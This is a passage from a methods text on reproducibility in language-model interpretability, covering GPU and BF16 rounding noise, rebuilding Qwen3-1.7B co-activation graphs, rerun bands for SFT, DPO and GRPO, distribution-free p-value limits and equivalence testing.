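Batch size, the number of texts that a model processes at once, changes the shapes of the matrices and can therefore change the result for a single text. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two answers for that row differed by up to 1,669. (This is an extreme case, because the terms were as large as a million and mostly cancelled out.)

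A model's results change when the batch size, hardware or software changes. Interpretability researchers usually control all three, so they can usually avoid this variation. Yuan and colleagues give the popular explanation that parallel threads finish in a random order, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mostly wrong for running a model, as opposed to training it. When it repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU, every result was *bit-identical*, meaning the same down to the last binary digit.

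### How large the differences are

Most measurements use the text that models generate. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most likely token, so the text should have been the same on every set-up. On a set of competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 (a slightly more precise 16-bit format) and zero in FP32. For the two ordinary chat models, it was below 2 points even in BF16. Reasoning models write much longer answers, and a single changed token can change the rest of an answer.

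Cooper and colleagues compared three GPU types on 12 combinations of model and benchmark. They also measured how much the gap in log-probability between the two most likely tokens shifted from one GPU to another:

| Arithmetic | Problems with different text on different GPUs | Median shift in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 31–100% | 0.063 |
| FP32, the library's own kernels | 0–0.51% | 0.00002–0.00004 |
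| FP32, kernels with a fixed order of addition | 0–0.08% | 0–0.000008 |

Even on one type of GPU, up to 25% of the BF16 answers changed between runs that grouped the texts into different batches.

A token changes only if the shift is larger than the gap between the top two candidates. Cooper and colleagues found that about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, and that for small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below a given size is roughly proportional to that size. So an error ten times smaller changes about a tenth as many tokens, but no level of precision eliminates the changes. The same reasoning applies to any cut-off with many candidates close to it.

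*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured how much token probabilities varied when each prompt was run 50 times in BF16 alongside different texts, on four kinds of chip. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. But the raw scores used to compute the probabilities varied by similar amounts throughout. Converting scores into probabilities hides this variation when one token is almost certain. Matching text from two machines is therefore not a good test of whether their activations match.

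Some apparent hardware noise comes from differences in the inputs. The Llama 3.2 chat template inserts the current date into the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues' runs continued past midnight, different GPUs received different prompts, and the share of problems with different text changed by up to 37.6 percentage points. They fixed the date in all of their reported experiments.

### How a small error becomes a different edge

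Suppose a feature dictionary keeps the 50 strongest features, and the 50th and 51st have strengths of 2.004 and 2.001. An error of 0.004 can swap them. One feature's reported strength then falls from about 2 to zero, a change about 500 times the size of the error. Building the co-activation graph for Qwen3-1.7B involves three such selections in a row: the 50 strongest features at each layer, the 2,000 largest products for each passage, and the 10,000 heaviest edges.

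Many edges have weights close to the last cut-off. In the base model's graph, a quarter of the edges have weights between 14.3 and 17.2, which is about 860 edges per unit of weight. The cut-off is somewhere below 14.3, where the edges are probably even denser. As a rough estimate, about 100 edges are within 1% of the cut-off, and changing individual weights by a few percent could swap a couple of hundred edges.

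*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows numerical instability in a small artificial model. Bal trained a good sparse autoencoder and a deliberately bad one, then counted how many known features each recovered (a cosine similarity of at least 0.90) and how many of the matching latents never fired when their feature was present. On Linux, the bad autoencoder recovered 18 features, and three of the matching latents never fired. On Windows, with the same version of PyTorch, it recovered 19, and four never fired. The good autoencoder's counts were the same on both systems, and the continuous measurements agreed to four decimal places.

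Bal attributes the change to one feature close to both the similarity threshold and the cut-off for the strongest features. But that feature's similarity was 0.924, which is not very close to the 0.90 threshold. The rounding differences may have grown while the autoencoder trained, rather than affecting only the final comparison.

### The Qwen3-1.7B graph that would not rebuild

After submitting their paper, Chen and colleagues found they could not reproduce their own base graph, even with the same weights, code, libraries, texts and feature dictionaries. The new graph was 0.0367 away from the archived one, which means about 187 of the 10,000 edges had been replaced. This is about the distance between two SFT runs that differ only in their seed (0.034 to 0.038).

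Chen and colleagues wrote down their diagnostic plan before running it. Job records showed that every graph that failed to rebuild exactly came from an L40S or A100 GPU, and every graph that rebuilt exactly came from an H100 or H200, which share an architecture. The team then rebuilt four of the archived graphs on the original type of GPU, and all four were bit-identical. On an H200, the same graphs differed from the archived versions by 0.03 to 0.037. Building a graph twice in one job also gave identical results. One of the failing graphs was a month newer than the others, which rules out the date as the cause. Chen and colleagues presume that the BF16 calculations take different numerical paths on different architectures and reorder the edges near the cut-off.

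Many of the archived comparisons had set a base graph from one type of GPU against trained models' graphs from another. The DPO results suffered most. For each training length, Chen and colleagues had counted how many of the four runs were "outside the band", meaning further from the base model than any two reruns were from each other:

| DPO training steps | Outside the band, archived graphs | Outside the band, all graphs on one architecture |
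|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 29 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 60 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Chen and colleagues withdrew the submitted paper's claim that more training has a clearer effect, which they had based on the archived counts, after the rebuild changed those counts. The distances had barely moved. At 29 steps, the four runs were 0.0323 to 0.0365 from the base before the rebuild and 0.0317 to 0.0356 after it. They were so close to the edge of the band that these small shifts changed the counts. All five SFT runs were outside their band in both versions.

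Two builds of the base model on different GPUs were 0.0367 apart, the same distance as between the base model and the most displaced DPO run on the same architecture. Reruns of DPO were about 0.03 apart, and DPO's displacement hardly grew between 12 and 60 steps. Any small change to the weights may give a new set of BF16 rounding errors, which swaps a similar number of edges near the cut-off however little the model has learned. Much of DPO's displacement would then be rounding noise, which would also explain why mixing GPU types added so little to the DPO distances. Rebuilding the base and DPO graphs in FP32 would test this, because the distances should shrink if rounding causes them.

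Chen and colleagues had deleted the checkpoint of one GRPO run, so they could not rebuild its graph, and the GRPO comparison went from six runs to five. They also recomputed five files of summary statistics, such as how evenly the model uses its features, on an H200. None of the files matched its archived version at the stored precision, so the team now treats those statistics as descriptive only.

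### When rounding produces a large z-score

Edge Jaccard, which counts shared edges, exaggerates small changes near the cut-off. Weighted edge cosine instead compares the edge weights of two graphs, so edges with small weights have little influence. Between GRPO runs, the edge Jaccard was about 0.963 and the weighted cosine about 0.999.

The similarities were so stable that rounding caused a different problem. Chen and colleagues had stored them to four decimal places, and the 15 pairs of GRPO runs took only three values: 0.9989, 0.9990 and 0.9991. Their standard deviation was 0.000046, less than half the smallest difference that four decimals can record. The similarity between the base model and the SFT model was 0.9976, about 0.0014 below the GRPO pairs. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation gave z = −30.7, which appeared in an earlier draft.

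The reported figures are consistent with 12 pairs at 0.9990, two at 0.9991 and one at 0.9989. If one of the two pairs at 0.9991 had rounded to 0.9990, z would have been about −37. If a third pair had rounded up to 0.9991, z would have been about −27. If all 15 had rounded to 0.9990, the standard deviation would have been zero and z undefined.

Chen and colleagues withdrew the number and adopted a *precision rule*, under which they calculate a z-score only if the standard deviation between runs is larger than the last decimal place recorded. Edge Jaccard easily meets this condition because its standard deviation is at least 0.0011 and it is recorded to four decimal places.

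The SFT result did not depend on the bad score. SFT still stood out from its reruns when the team recomputed the weighted cosine at full precision, which they could do because they had saved the graphs' edge weights as well as the rounded similarities.

### Training twice with the same seed

Rebuilding a graph on the same type of GPU gave identical results, but retraining a model did not. Chen and colleagues' longer DPO runs used the same seeds as the 12-step ones, but the two sets' losses differed from the second step onward.

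To find out why, they trained one seed twice on the same machine, once with the original code and once with the modified code for longer runs. The batches were identical. The two runs agreed exactly for five steps and then diverged. A new run of the original code also failed to match the earlier run of the same code, this time on a different machine with the same model of GPU. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training is not reproducible at a fixed seed, presumably because of BF16 arithmetic. (None of these pairs shared both the code and the machine, so the evidence is slightly weaker than a plain repeat would have been.)

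Thinking Machines Lab offers a likely reason for the contrast between training and reading activations. A forward pass normally involves no operation in which threads race to add to the same total. Training also requires a backward pass, where a common attention routine has such a race.

So a seed is not a substitute for a saved checkpoint. If a researcher deletes the weights, running the training script again will probably produce a different model. One benefit is that the differences between Chen and colleagues' DPO reruns include this unplanned variation as well as the effect of the seed. (The main DPO reruns all saw the training examples in the same order, so data order adds nothing to those differences.)

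### A rebuild test

The test below measures the *numerical floor*, which is how much a result changes when the weights, settings and texts stay the same. In the notation introduced at the start, where e is the computing environment, the floor is the largest difference

|T(M; c, x, e) − T(M; c, x, e′)|

across the environments that the researcher tried. For graphs, it is the largest displacement between two builds. Here are the steps in order:

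1. **Check the inputs.** Compare the exact token IDs that the model receives in each run. This catches problems like the date in the Llama template.
2. **Rebuild in the same job.** The results should be bit-identical. If they aren't, something in the code is random, such as an unset seed or a varying batch size, and needs fixing first. Comparing file hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents) is a quick way to do this, but the files must not contain timings. Bal's first attempt failed because the running time was in the file, although the scientific results were identical.
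3. **Rebuild on a second machine.** Use the same type of GPU first and then a different one. If there is no second machine, changing the batch size is a cheap way to expose rounding differences. In Cooper and colleagues' tests on the A100 and H100, every batch size above one changed the result for a given row, even in FP32.
4. **Rebuild at higher precision.** If the difference between machines shrinks in FP32, rounding is the cause. The weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter model take up only about 7 GB in FP32. For larger models, Yuan and colleagues provide a method that stores the weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32. It is worth checking the software settings, because some GPU kernels that are nominally FP32 first round their inputs to a shorter format.
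5. **Record the floor for each statistic.** An average and a graph from the same activations can have very different floors. The record should include the GPU model, driver, library versions, precision and batch size. It also helps to save more edges than the graph needs, such as 11,000 for a cut-off of 10,000, so that others can see how many were close.
6. **Compute every checkpoint in one environment.** This includes the base model and all the reruns. If one graph has to move to another GPU, all of them should move.
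7. **Don't interpret differences below the floor.** Either lower the floor, for example by switching to FP32, or report a non-detection.

The test needs a positive control. Bal changes a count by two or a continuous result by 1% and requires the test to fail. Bal requires byte-identical files within one fixed environment. Elsewhere, results must agree to one part in 10,000, and counts that depend on a threshold may differ by one. This is more realistic than requiring identical files from every computer.

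The noise floor is above zero even when a rebuild on one machine is bit-identical, because the machine repeats the same rounding errors. Two checkpoints have different weights, so their rounding errors differ even in a shared environment. The floor should therefore be measured by rebuilding graphs in different environments. Reruns of the training recipe also include this noise, provided that all their graphs are built in one environment.

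For the Qwen3-1.7B graphs in BF16, the floor is about 0.037. The SFT runs are 0.057 to 0.062 from the base model, clearly above the floor. None of the 12 DPO measurements (four at each of three step counts) is clearly above it, so DPO's displacement should not be attributed to training until someone repeats the measurement with a lower floor.

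## Comparing a difference with the variation between reruns

The numerical floor accounts only for variation from recomputing a result on the same weights. Repeating the fine-tuning also changes the weights, and the new model may be almost as far from the first fine-tuned model as that model is from its base. One base model and one fine-tuned descendant are enough to measure the distance between them, but not how much of it a second fine-tuning run would reproduce.

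Variation between reruns doesn't matter if the question is about one specific checkpoint. An auditor who wants to know how a released model differs from its base needs only those two models. But "SFT changes the graph" and "DPO changes it less than SFT" are claims about every model the training recipe could have produced, and one model is weak evidence about the rest.

Accuracy from a single training run can be misleading. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and built five more training corpora because accuracy was not improving. It then trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect it had measured from changing the data or the recipe.

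A single run can still get the direction of a change right. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five fine-tuned models for each combination of base model and dataset, and fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score in every case. But the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82, so one run per dataset could easily rank two datasets in the wrong order.

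Very large effects need fewer reruns. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of AI tutors, trained each condition once and acknowledges that it has no estimate of the variation between runs. But its main finding is a collapse in 100% of cases at every LoRA size it tried, and again on 200 new cases. The different sizes served as a kind of rerun, so the collapse is unlikely to be luck. With one run per size, though, the data can't show whether one size is slightly better than another.

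### Building the band

The remedy is to train the model several times and use the distances between the reruns as a yardstick:

1. Train k models from the same base with the same recipe, changing only the seed. Set the seed before the code creates the added LoRA weights, or it may control only the order of the data. (This happened with the first SFT checkpoint in the Qwen3-1.7B study.)
2. Build the graphs of the base and of every run in one computing environment.
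3. Measure the distance between every two runs. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so four runs give six distances. The range of these distances is the *rerun band*.
4. Measure the distance from the base to each run.
5. Count the base distances that are larger than every distance in the band. These are "outside" the band.

Chen and colleagues did this for each of their recipes. In the table, distances are displacements, and all the graphs behind a row come from one type of GPU:

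| Recipe | Reruns | Between runs | Base to run | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B, larger band | 20 | 0.0298–0.0390 | 0.0571–0.0635 | 20 of 20 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| SFT of all weights, Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 4 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
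| DPO, 29 steps | 4 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 4 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO | 5 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

(The fifth SFT distance in the first row belongs to the original SFT checkpoint, which is not one of the four reruns.)

Every SFT run is much farther from the base than any two runs are from each other. Two runs are still more than half as far from each other as either is from the base, so a large part of any single before-and-after difference is specific to that run. Chen and colleagues registered the Llama replication before they had any Llama results, and there the smallest distance from the base is 1.7 times the largest distance between runs. When they fine-tuned all of Qwen's weights instead of a small set of LoRA weights, the graph moved about five times as far, and every run's distance from the base was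 again outside the range of distances between those runs.

DPO's distances from the base model are 0.95 to 1.12 times the largest distance between runs. These ratios are so close to 1 that building all the graphs on one type of GPU changed the counts enough to remove the apparent trend with training. The band is probably also too narrow, because the main DPO runs all saw the training examples in the same order. When Chen and colleagues trained four new 29-step runs, each with the examples in a different order, none was outside its band.

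The band tends to widen with more runs, because more pairs give more chances for an unusually large distance. For SFT, its upper end rose from 0.0381 with four runs to 0.0390 with 20. This increase is harmless for SFT, but a few more DPO reruns might put every DPO run inside the band. Counts from bands with different numbers of runs are therefore not quite comparable.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether the verdicts depend on counting edges. They repeated the comparison with four other measures, two of which don't use a feature dictionary at all:

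| Measure | SFT (20 runs) | DPO, 29 steps | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Jaccard | 20 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Weighted edge cosine | 20 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Difference in average feature strengths | 20 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Distance between activations | 20 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| CKA | 20 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

CKA (centred kernel alignment) scores the similarity of two sets of activations and ignores rotations. SFT is outside its band on every measure. The number of DPO runs outside the band ranges from zero to three of four depending on the measure, which is a good reason not to report the count from any single measure as DPO's result.

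### What k runs can certify

Results like this are often expressed as z-scores. For the original SFT checkpoint, the base distance is 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between runs. But the standard deviation comes from six distances among four runs, which are too few to show what the far tail of the distribution looks like. We therefore can't rely on the tiny probability that a normal distribution would give for a difference this large arising by chance.

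Chen and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee that needs no assumption about the distribution. It applies to the k + 1 graphs made up of the base and its k reruns, assuming that the base behaves like one more rerun. A graph is the odd one out if all its distances to the others are larger than every distance among the others. When all k reruns are outside the band, the base is the odd one out.

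Two graphs can't both be the odd one out. Suppose A and C both were, and take any third graph G. Since A is the odd one out, A is further from G than C is. Since C is the odd one out, C is further from G than A is. Both can't be true, so at most one of the k + 1 graphs has this property. If the base is no different from the runs, each graph is equally likely to be the one, and the probability that it is the base is at most

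p = 1 / (k + 1)

Four runs therefore can't give a p-value below 1/5, even when the base is 17.8 standard deviations away. Reaching the conventional 0.05 takes 19 runs, all of them outside. The 20-run SFT band gives 1/21, or about 0.048. If only one particular run is outside, the limit is weaker, at 1/k. Counting pairs instead of runs doesn't lower the limit, even though 20 runs give 190 pairs.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, the four SFT runs were 0.0571 to 0.0615 from the base and the four DPO runs were 0.0317 to 0.0356 from it, so the ranges don't overlap. If the recipe made no difference, all 70 ways of choosing four of the eight runs as the SFT group would be equally likely, and only two of them put that group entirely at the top or entirely at the bottom. The probability of ranges this cleanly separated is therefore at most 2/70, or 1/35. With three runs per recipe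 it would be 2/20, which is above 0.05. Chen and colleagues calculated the 1/35 after seeing the data. It is evidence that the two recipes move the graph by different amounts, but unlike the band, it doesn't test whether either recipe moves the graph further than its own noise.

A low limit on p is not the same as a good chance of finding an effect. For that, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses the standard formula for comparing two averages:

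n ≈ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ)²

Here n is the number of runs per recipe, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the difference to detect with 90% probability at the 5% level. With σ = 4.4 points, detecting the team's largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. The team did not have the resources for either. These numbers are rough because the team estimated σ from only three runs, but halving the effect always roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

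### The base is not one more run

The 1/(k + 1) limit assumes that the base and the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any result. This can't be literally true, because every run starts from the base.

Suppose that each run moves away from the base in two steps at right angles. The first has length a and is the same in every run, so it is the recipe's consistent effect. The second has length b and a direction specific to the run, at right angles to the second step of every other run. Each run is then √(a² + b²) from the base, and two runs are √2 · b apart. If the recipe has no consistent effect (a = 0), each run is b from the base and about 1.41 · b from every other run.

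The base distance exceeds the distance between runs only when the consistent effect, a, is larger than the run-specific effect, b. A smaller effect can stay inside the band even if it is perfectly consistent, and adding more reruns doesn't help. In this picture, a distance outside the band is strong evidence of a consistent change, but a distance inside it is only weak evidence that there is none.

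Edge Jaccard doesn't follow this geometry exactly, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that their limit is conservative for these graphs. The base may also behave more like an ordinary rerun, because rounding errors near the cut-off affect its graph just as they affect each run's graph.

A more sensitive check is to count the edges that are in the base graph and in none of the runs, and compare that count with the number of edges found only in run 1, only in run 2, and so on. If a recipe consistently removes the same edges, the base graph's count will be high even when the total distance is unremarkable. The smallest possible p-value is still 1/(k + 1), because under exchangeability each of the k + 1 graphs is equally likely to have the highest count.

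### Pairs that share a run

Six distances among four runs contain less information than six independent measurements. For example, three runs' Greek accuracy scores differ by 7.5, 0.2 and 7.7 points. Two of these gaps are large only because both include the run that scored 68.7.

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took tools such as a refusal direction (a direction in the activations that makes a model refuse requests) from one model and used them in another, for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models. They computed error bars by resampling models instead of pairs, because the pairs share models. This made the intervals two to three times as wide.

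The base distances are not independent either, because they all involve the same base graph. A problem with that graph would shift all of them together. Finding five of five runs outside the band is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and it is worth rebuilding the base graph before relying on that result.

### Why one recipe's band doesn't fit another

Reusing a band from a similar recipe saves the compute of retraining, but it can lead to wrong conclusions. In the table of bands, two runs that fine-tuned all of Qwen's weights with SFT were 0.095 to 0.126 apart, about three times as far apart as two LoRA runs with the same data, number of steps and learning rate. Using the full fine-tuning band for the LoRA runs would make their distance of about 0.06 from the base look like noise, while using the LoRA band for full fine-tuning would make ordinary variation between runs look like a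 large effect.

A band of variation measured from one training method's reruns sometimes works for another method. Chen and colleagues first compared SFT with the variation between GRPO runs. Their conclusion held because the SFT and GRPO bands had similar widths, but they had to build the SFT band to find that out.

Each statistic also needs its own estimate of the variation between reruns. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model three times on each of two datasets and measured how much its internal representation of social groups shifted. The standard deviation across runs was only 0.003 on both datasets. This suggests that the measure is stable, but a graph or a set of attention heads from the same models may vary more between runs.

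### GRPO and the limits of a non-detection

All five GRPO runs are inside their band, and the base distances cover almost the same range as the distances between runs. The model clearly did change, though, so these distances don't show that reinforcement learning leaves its internals alone. The GRPO model's accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems was 0.36 higher than the base model's (95% interval 0.21 to 0.50). When Chen and colleagues compared activations directly on 200 prompts, GRPO had moved them by 25.5 on average, compared with 41.9 for SFT.

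So the graph on general text can't separate GRPO's effect from the variation between GRPO runs. The runs differ in more than their seeds, which makes the band wider than seed variation alone would and a real effect harder to detect. A shared change smaller than the run-specific changes would also go unnoticed, as in the right-angle example. And this was a light form of GRPO on a small model, so we can't generalize the result to long reinforcement-learning runs on larger ones.

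A non-detection is more useful with a statement of what the test could have detected. The GRPO band flags any shift in edge Jaccard of 0.0023 or more at two standard deviations, which is about a tenth of SFT's shift. An effect as large as SFT's would therefore have been obvious. (The figure comes from ten distances that share five runs, so it isn't a proper power calculation.)

To claim that GRPO's effect is negligible, a researcher would need an *equivalence test*. An ordinary test assumes there is no difference unless the data show otherwise, so a small or noisy study can easily miss a real one. An equivalence test assumes the difference is at least as large as some margin δ unless the data rule this out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) states in its plan, "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

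The usual method is two one-sided tests, one against a difference of −δ or lower and one against +δ or higher, and both must succeed. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) shows that, at the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval is entirely between −δ and +δ, and recommends reporting the interval with the margin δ. It treats each training run as one observation.

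Suppose the margin is 0.005 and the base distance exceeds the distance between runs by an estimated 0.001. If the 90% interval for this excess is −0.002 to 0.004, the two distances are equivalent within the margin. If the interval is −0.005 to 0.007, equivalence is not established. Both results would be "not significant" in an ordinary test for a difference.

Choosing the margin is the hard part, and it has to be done before anyone sees the results. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on ten models with a margin of 0.03, twice the tolerance it had found when comparing the scores of the best layers. For graph displacement, some fraction of SFT's effect might be a natural choice, since the instrument is known to detect that effect.

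If no equivalence margin can be justified in advance, researchers can instead report the tightest margin at which their data would pass the test, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports this margin but warns that it only rules out larger effects and doesn't establish equivalence. One of its replications had an estimated effect close to zero (−0.08 standard deviations), but the paper treats the result as inconclusive because the tightest margin was ±0.43, which is too wide to be useful.

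Chen and colleagues registered an equivalence analysis for GRPO, with a set margin and four runs at step 300. One run did not reach that step, so they made no equivalence claim. The other three differed from each other by 0.0373 on average, and from the base by the same amount. These figures come from only three runs and one base, with graphs from different types of GPU. Even a successful test would cover only this statistic on these texts.

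### Models pretrained from scratch

Fine-tuning reruns start from the same base model, so they share most of their initial weights. Pretraining reruns start from different random weights and usually see the data in a different order, so they can diverge more. They are also expensive, and few are public.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of reruns for the Pythia models. It adds nine training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the original runs, there are ten seeds per size, and each run has 154 checkpoints. The seed determines the initial weights and how the documents are shuffled and packed into training sequences.

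Most summary measures were consistent across seeds. Accuracy followed similar curves, as did probe results for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and named entities. Individual answers were less consistent. When van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's multiple-choice answers with those of the first seed, Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy but get different questions right, and their internals may well differ too.

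Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs were outliers, with sudden spikes in their training loss and lower final accuracy. A researcher who trained only one model of this size would have a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier. A band from four of these runs, chosen at random, would miss both outliers a third of the time and so understate the variation between reruns. The results don't show whether outliers are as common in much larger models.

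In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 configurations of small transformers, with two to 12 layers and up to 124 million parameters. The configurations also differed in number of heads, optimizer and whether they had feed-forward layers. They trained each configuration 50 times with different seeds, except the GPT-2 small configurations, which they trained five times each.

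Bali and colleagues matched heads by attention pattern rather than by index. They ran the same 100 prompts through two models and compared each head's pattern with that of every head in the same layer of the other model. They defined a head's stability as its highest cosine similarity, averaged over all the other runs.

In an eight-layer model, average stability was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Most configurations with eight or more layers had a similar dip in the middle, and the dip was larger in models with more layers. Longer prompts also reduced stability. Middle-layer heads were more likely than other heads to have their best match in a neighbouring layer. This fits the finding in *Start Making Sense(s)* that the key heads of nine Pythia-14M seeds were in different layers.

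A stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur, because attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have a positive similarity. Taking the best of 8 or 16 candidates raises the score further. The comparison between layers is more useful. If a head found in layer 5 of one model can't be found in another, ordinary variation between seeds is a plausible explanation. Failing to find a layer 1 head again would be more surprising.

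Training with the AdamW optimizer, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, also made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models, with little effect on prediction quality. Two separately trained models may therefore differ in how repeatable their heads are, and a band measured on one may not apply to the other. Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. They used different scores for the two (CKA for the residual stream), so the size of the gap is hard to interpret, but the result suggests that comparing residual-stream activations is safer than comparing individual heads.

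Separately trained models have no common base, so the first kind of band doesn't apply to them, but the two-group comparison does. A researcher who thinks some statistic grows with model size can calculate it for all ten seeds at each of two sizes and check whether the ranges overlap. If size made no difference, the chance of the ranges being fully separate would be at most 2 in 184,756.

This comparison is only possible where somebody has released versions of a model trained with different random seeds. Trott acknowledges that most models have no such releases, and that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because commercial and research interests determine which ones get trained. Trott suggests starting with families that support this kind of work, such as Pythia, and matching the question to the models available.

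### One public checkpoint per stage

The Tulu 3 series, with its one checkpoint per stage, is a typical public release. Its two reinforcement-learning runs started from the same DPO checkpoint, one with GRPO and the other with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. Chen and colleagues compared neighbouring stages and the two final models:

| Checkpoints compared | Edge Jaccard | Edges replaced, of 10,000 |
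|---|---|---|
| Base and SFT | 0.669 | about 1,980 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.796 | about 1,140 |
| DPO and PPO | 0.958 | about 210 |
| DPO and GRPO | 0.906 | about 490 |
| PPO and GRPO | 0.903 | about 510 |

The last row, which compares the two reinforcement-learning models, is the closest the series has to a rerun. The reinforcement-learning steps are no larger than this difference, so there is no evidence here that these steps changed the graph beyond ordinary variation. The SFT and DPO steps are two to four times as large.

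This reference is weak because it is a single pair, which has no spread. Even two true reruns could certify at best 1/3, and these runs are not true reruns because their algorithms and the rest of their recipes differ. Those differences probably put the pair further apart than two reruns would be, but a single pair can't guarantee that. The reference also applies only to reinforcement learning, not to SFT or DPO.

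Two SFT runs that trained all of Qwen3-1.7B's weights were already about as far apart after 29 steps as the two final Tulu models. Tulu's own SFT and DPO stages also train all the weights, on far more data, and reruns of them could vary even more. Chen and colleagues measured the variation between DPO reruns, but they used LoRA and 398 pairs of answers, so they did not apply that result to Tulu's DPO stage, which used 271,000 pairs.

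They also looked for a second public DPO checkpoint, but the only candidate was a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. Rerunning Tulu's DPO stage two or three times would have taken more than the roughly 35 GPU-hours they estimate for all their original results.

With one checkpoint per stage, a comparison supports claims about the released models but not about the training recipe. Anyone can check that Tulu 3's DPO checkpoint differs from its SFT parent in about 1,140 of the 10,000 strongest edges, but showing that DPO replaces about 1,140 edges would take reruns that nobody has published.

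## Explaining and reporting a finding that holds in only one checkpoint

A researcher finds an attention head that does some job in one model, looks for it in a second model and finds nothing. It is tempting to conclude that the second model works differently. But a badly chosen layer, too few prompts or a model that can't do the task would give the same pair of results. Five questions help to separate these explanations:

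1. Does the second model show the behaviour at all?
2. Does the instrument pass a positive control in the second model?
3. Was the test sensitive enough to find an effect of the expected size?
4. Does the result survive matching by operating point?
5. Is the difference between the two effects larger than its own error?

The order of the questions matters because a "no" early on makes the later ones pointless. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) left the smallest Pythia model out of its analysis of indirect object identification because that model never learned the task. Any circuit extracted from it would have described how the model fails at the task.

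A positive control can show that a test was too insensitive to detect a change. In a side check on how evenly generated text uses features, Chen and colleagues decided in advance to count a change of 0.5 standard deviations as a collapse, and no run reached it. As a positive control, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 2.0, an extreme increase that makes generated text more random. The measure moved in the expected direction, but by only 0.21. The 0.5 cut-off would have missed even this change, so the test is weak evidence that GRPO leaves feature use unchanged.

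When each trial has a yes-or-no outcome, you can calculate a test's sensitivity from the number of trials. If the test finds no hits in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. For 20 trials, the limit is about 14%.

### Testing the difference between two effects

Suppose steering shifts a score by 0.30 in model A and by 0.15 in model B, each with a standard error of 0.10. Then z is 3 for A and 1.5 for B. With the usual cut-off of 1.96, the effect is significant in A but not in B, and many papers would report that it exists only in A.

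That conclusion is about the difference between the models, which needs its own test. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.141

so z = 0.15 / 0.141, or about 1.1. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.13 to 0.43. The effect could be somewhat larger in B, or much larger in A.

The two estimates usually aren't independent if both models ran on the same texts. If their errors have a correlation of r, the formula becomes

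z = (d_A − d_B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

where d is each model's effect and SE its standard error. With r = 0.5, the same numbers give z = 1.5, and with r = 0.9 they give 3.4. Without any pairing, it would take about 3.4 times as much data from each model for a difference of 0.15 to reach z = 1.96.

Comparing error bars by eye can also miss a significant difference. If both standard errors were 0.05, the two 95% intervals would overlap (0.20 to 0.40 and 0.05 to 0.25), but z for the difference would be 2.1.

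Sometimes the difference between checkpoints is real. In the Qwen3-1.7B study, GRPO raised function-calling accuracy by 0.36 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.50) and SFT raised it by 0.11 (−0.03 to 0.24). The gap is 0.25, and treating the two gains as independent gives a standard error of about 0.10, so z is about 2.5. The true z is probably higher, because both gains use the same base score and its error cancels when they are subtracted. But these intervals only describe variation over 100 problems, so they support the claim that this GRPO checkpoint gained more than this SFT checkpoint, not that GRPO generally beats SFT.

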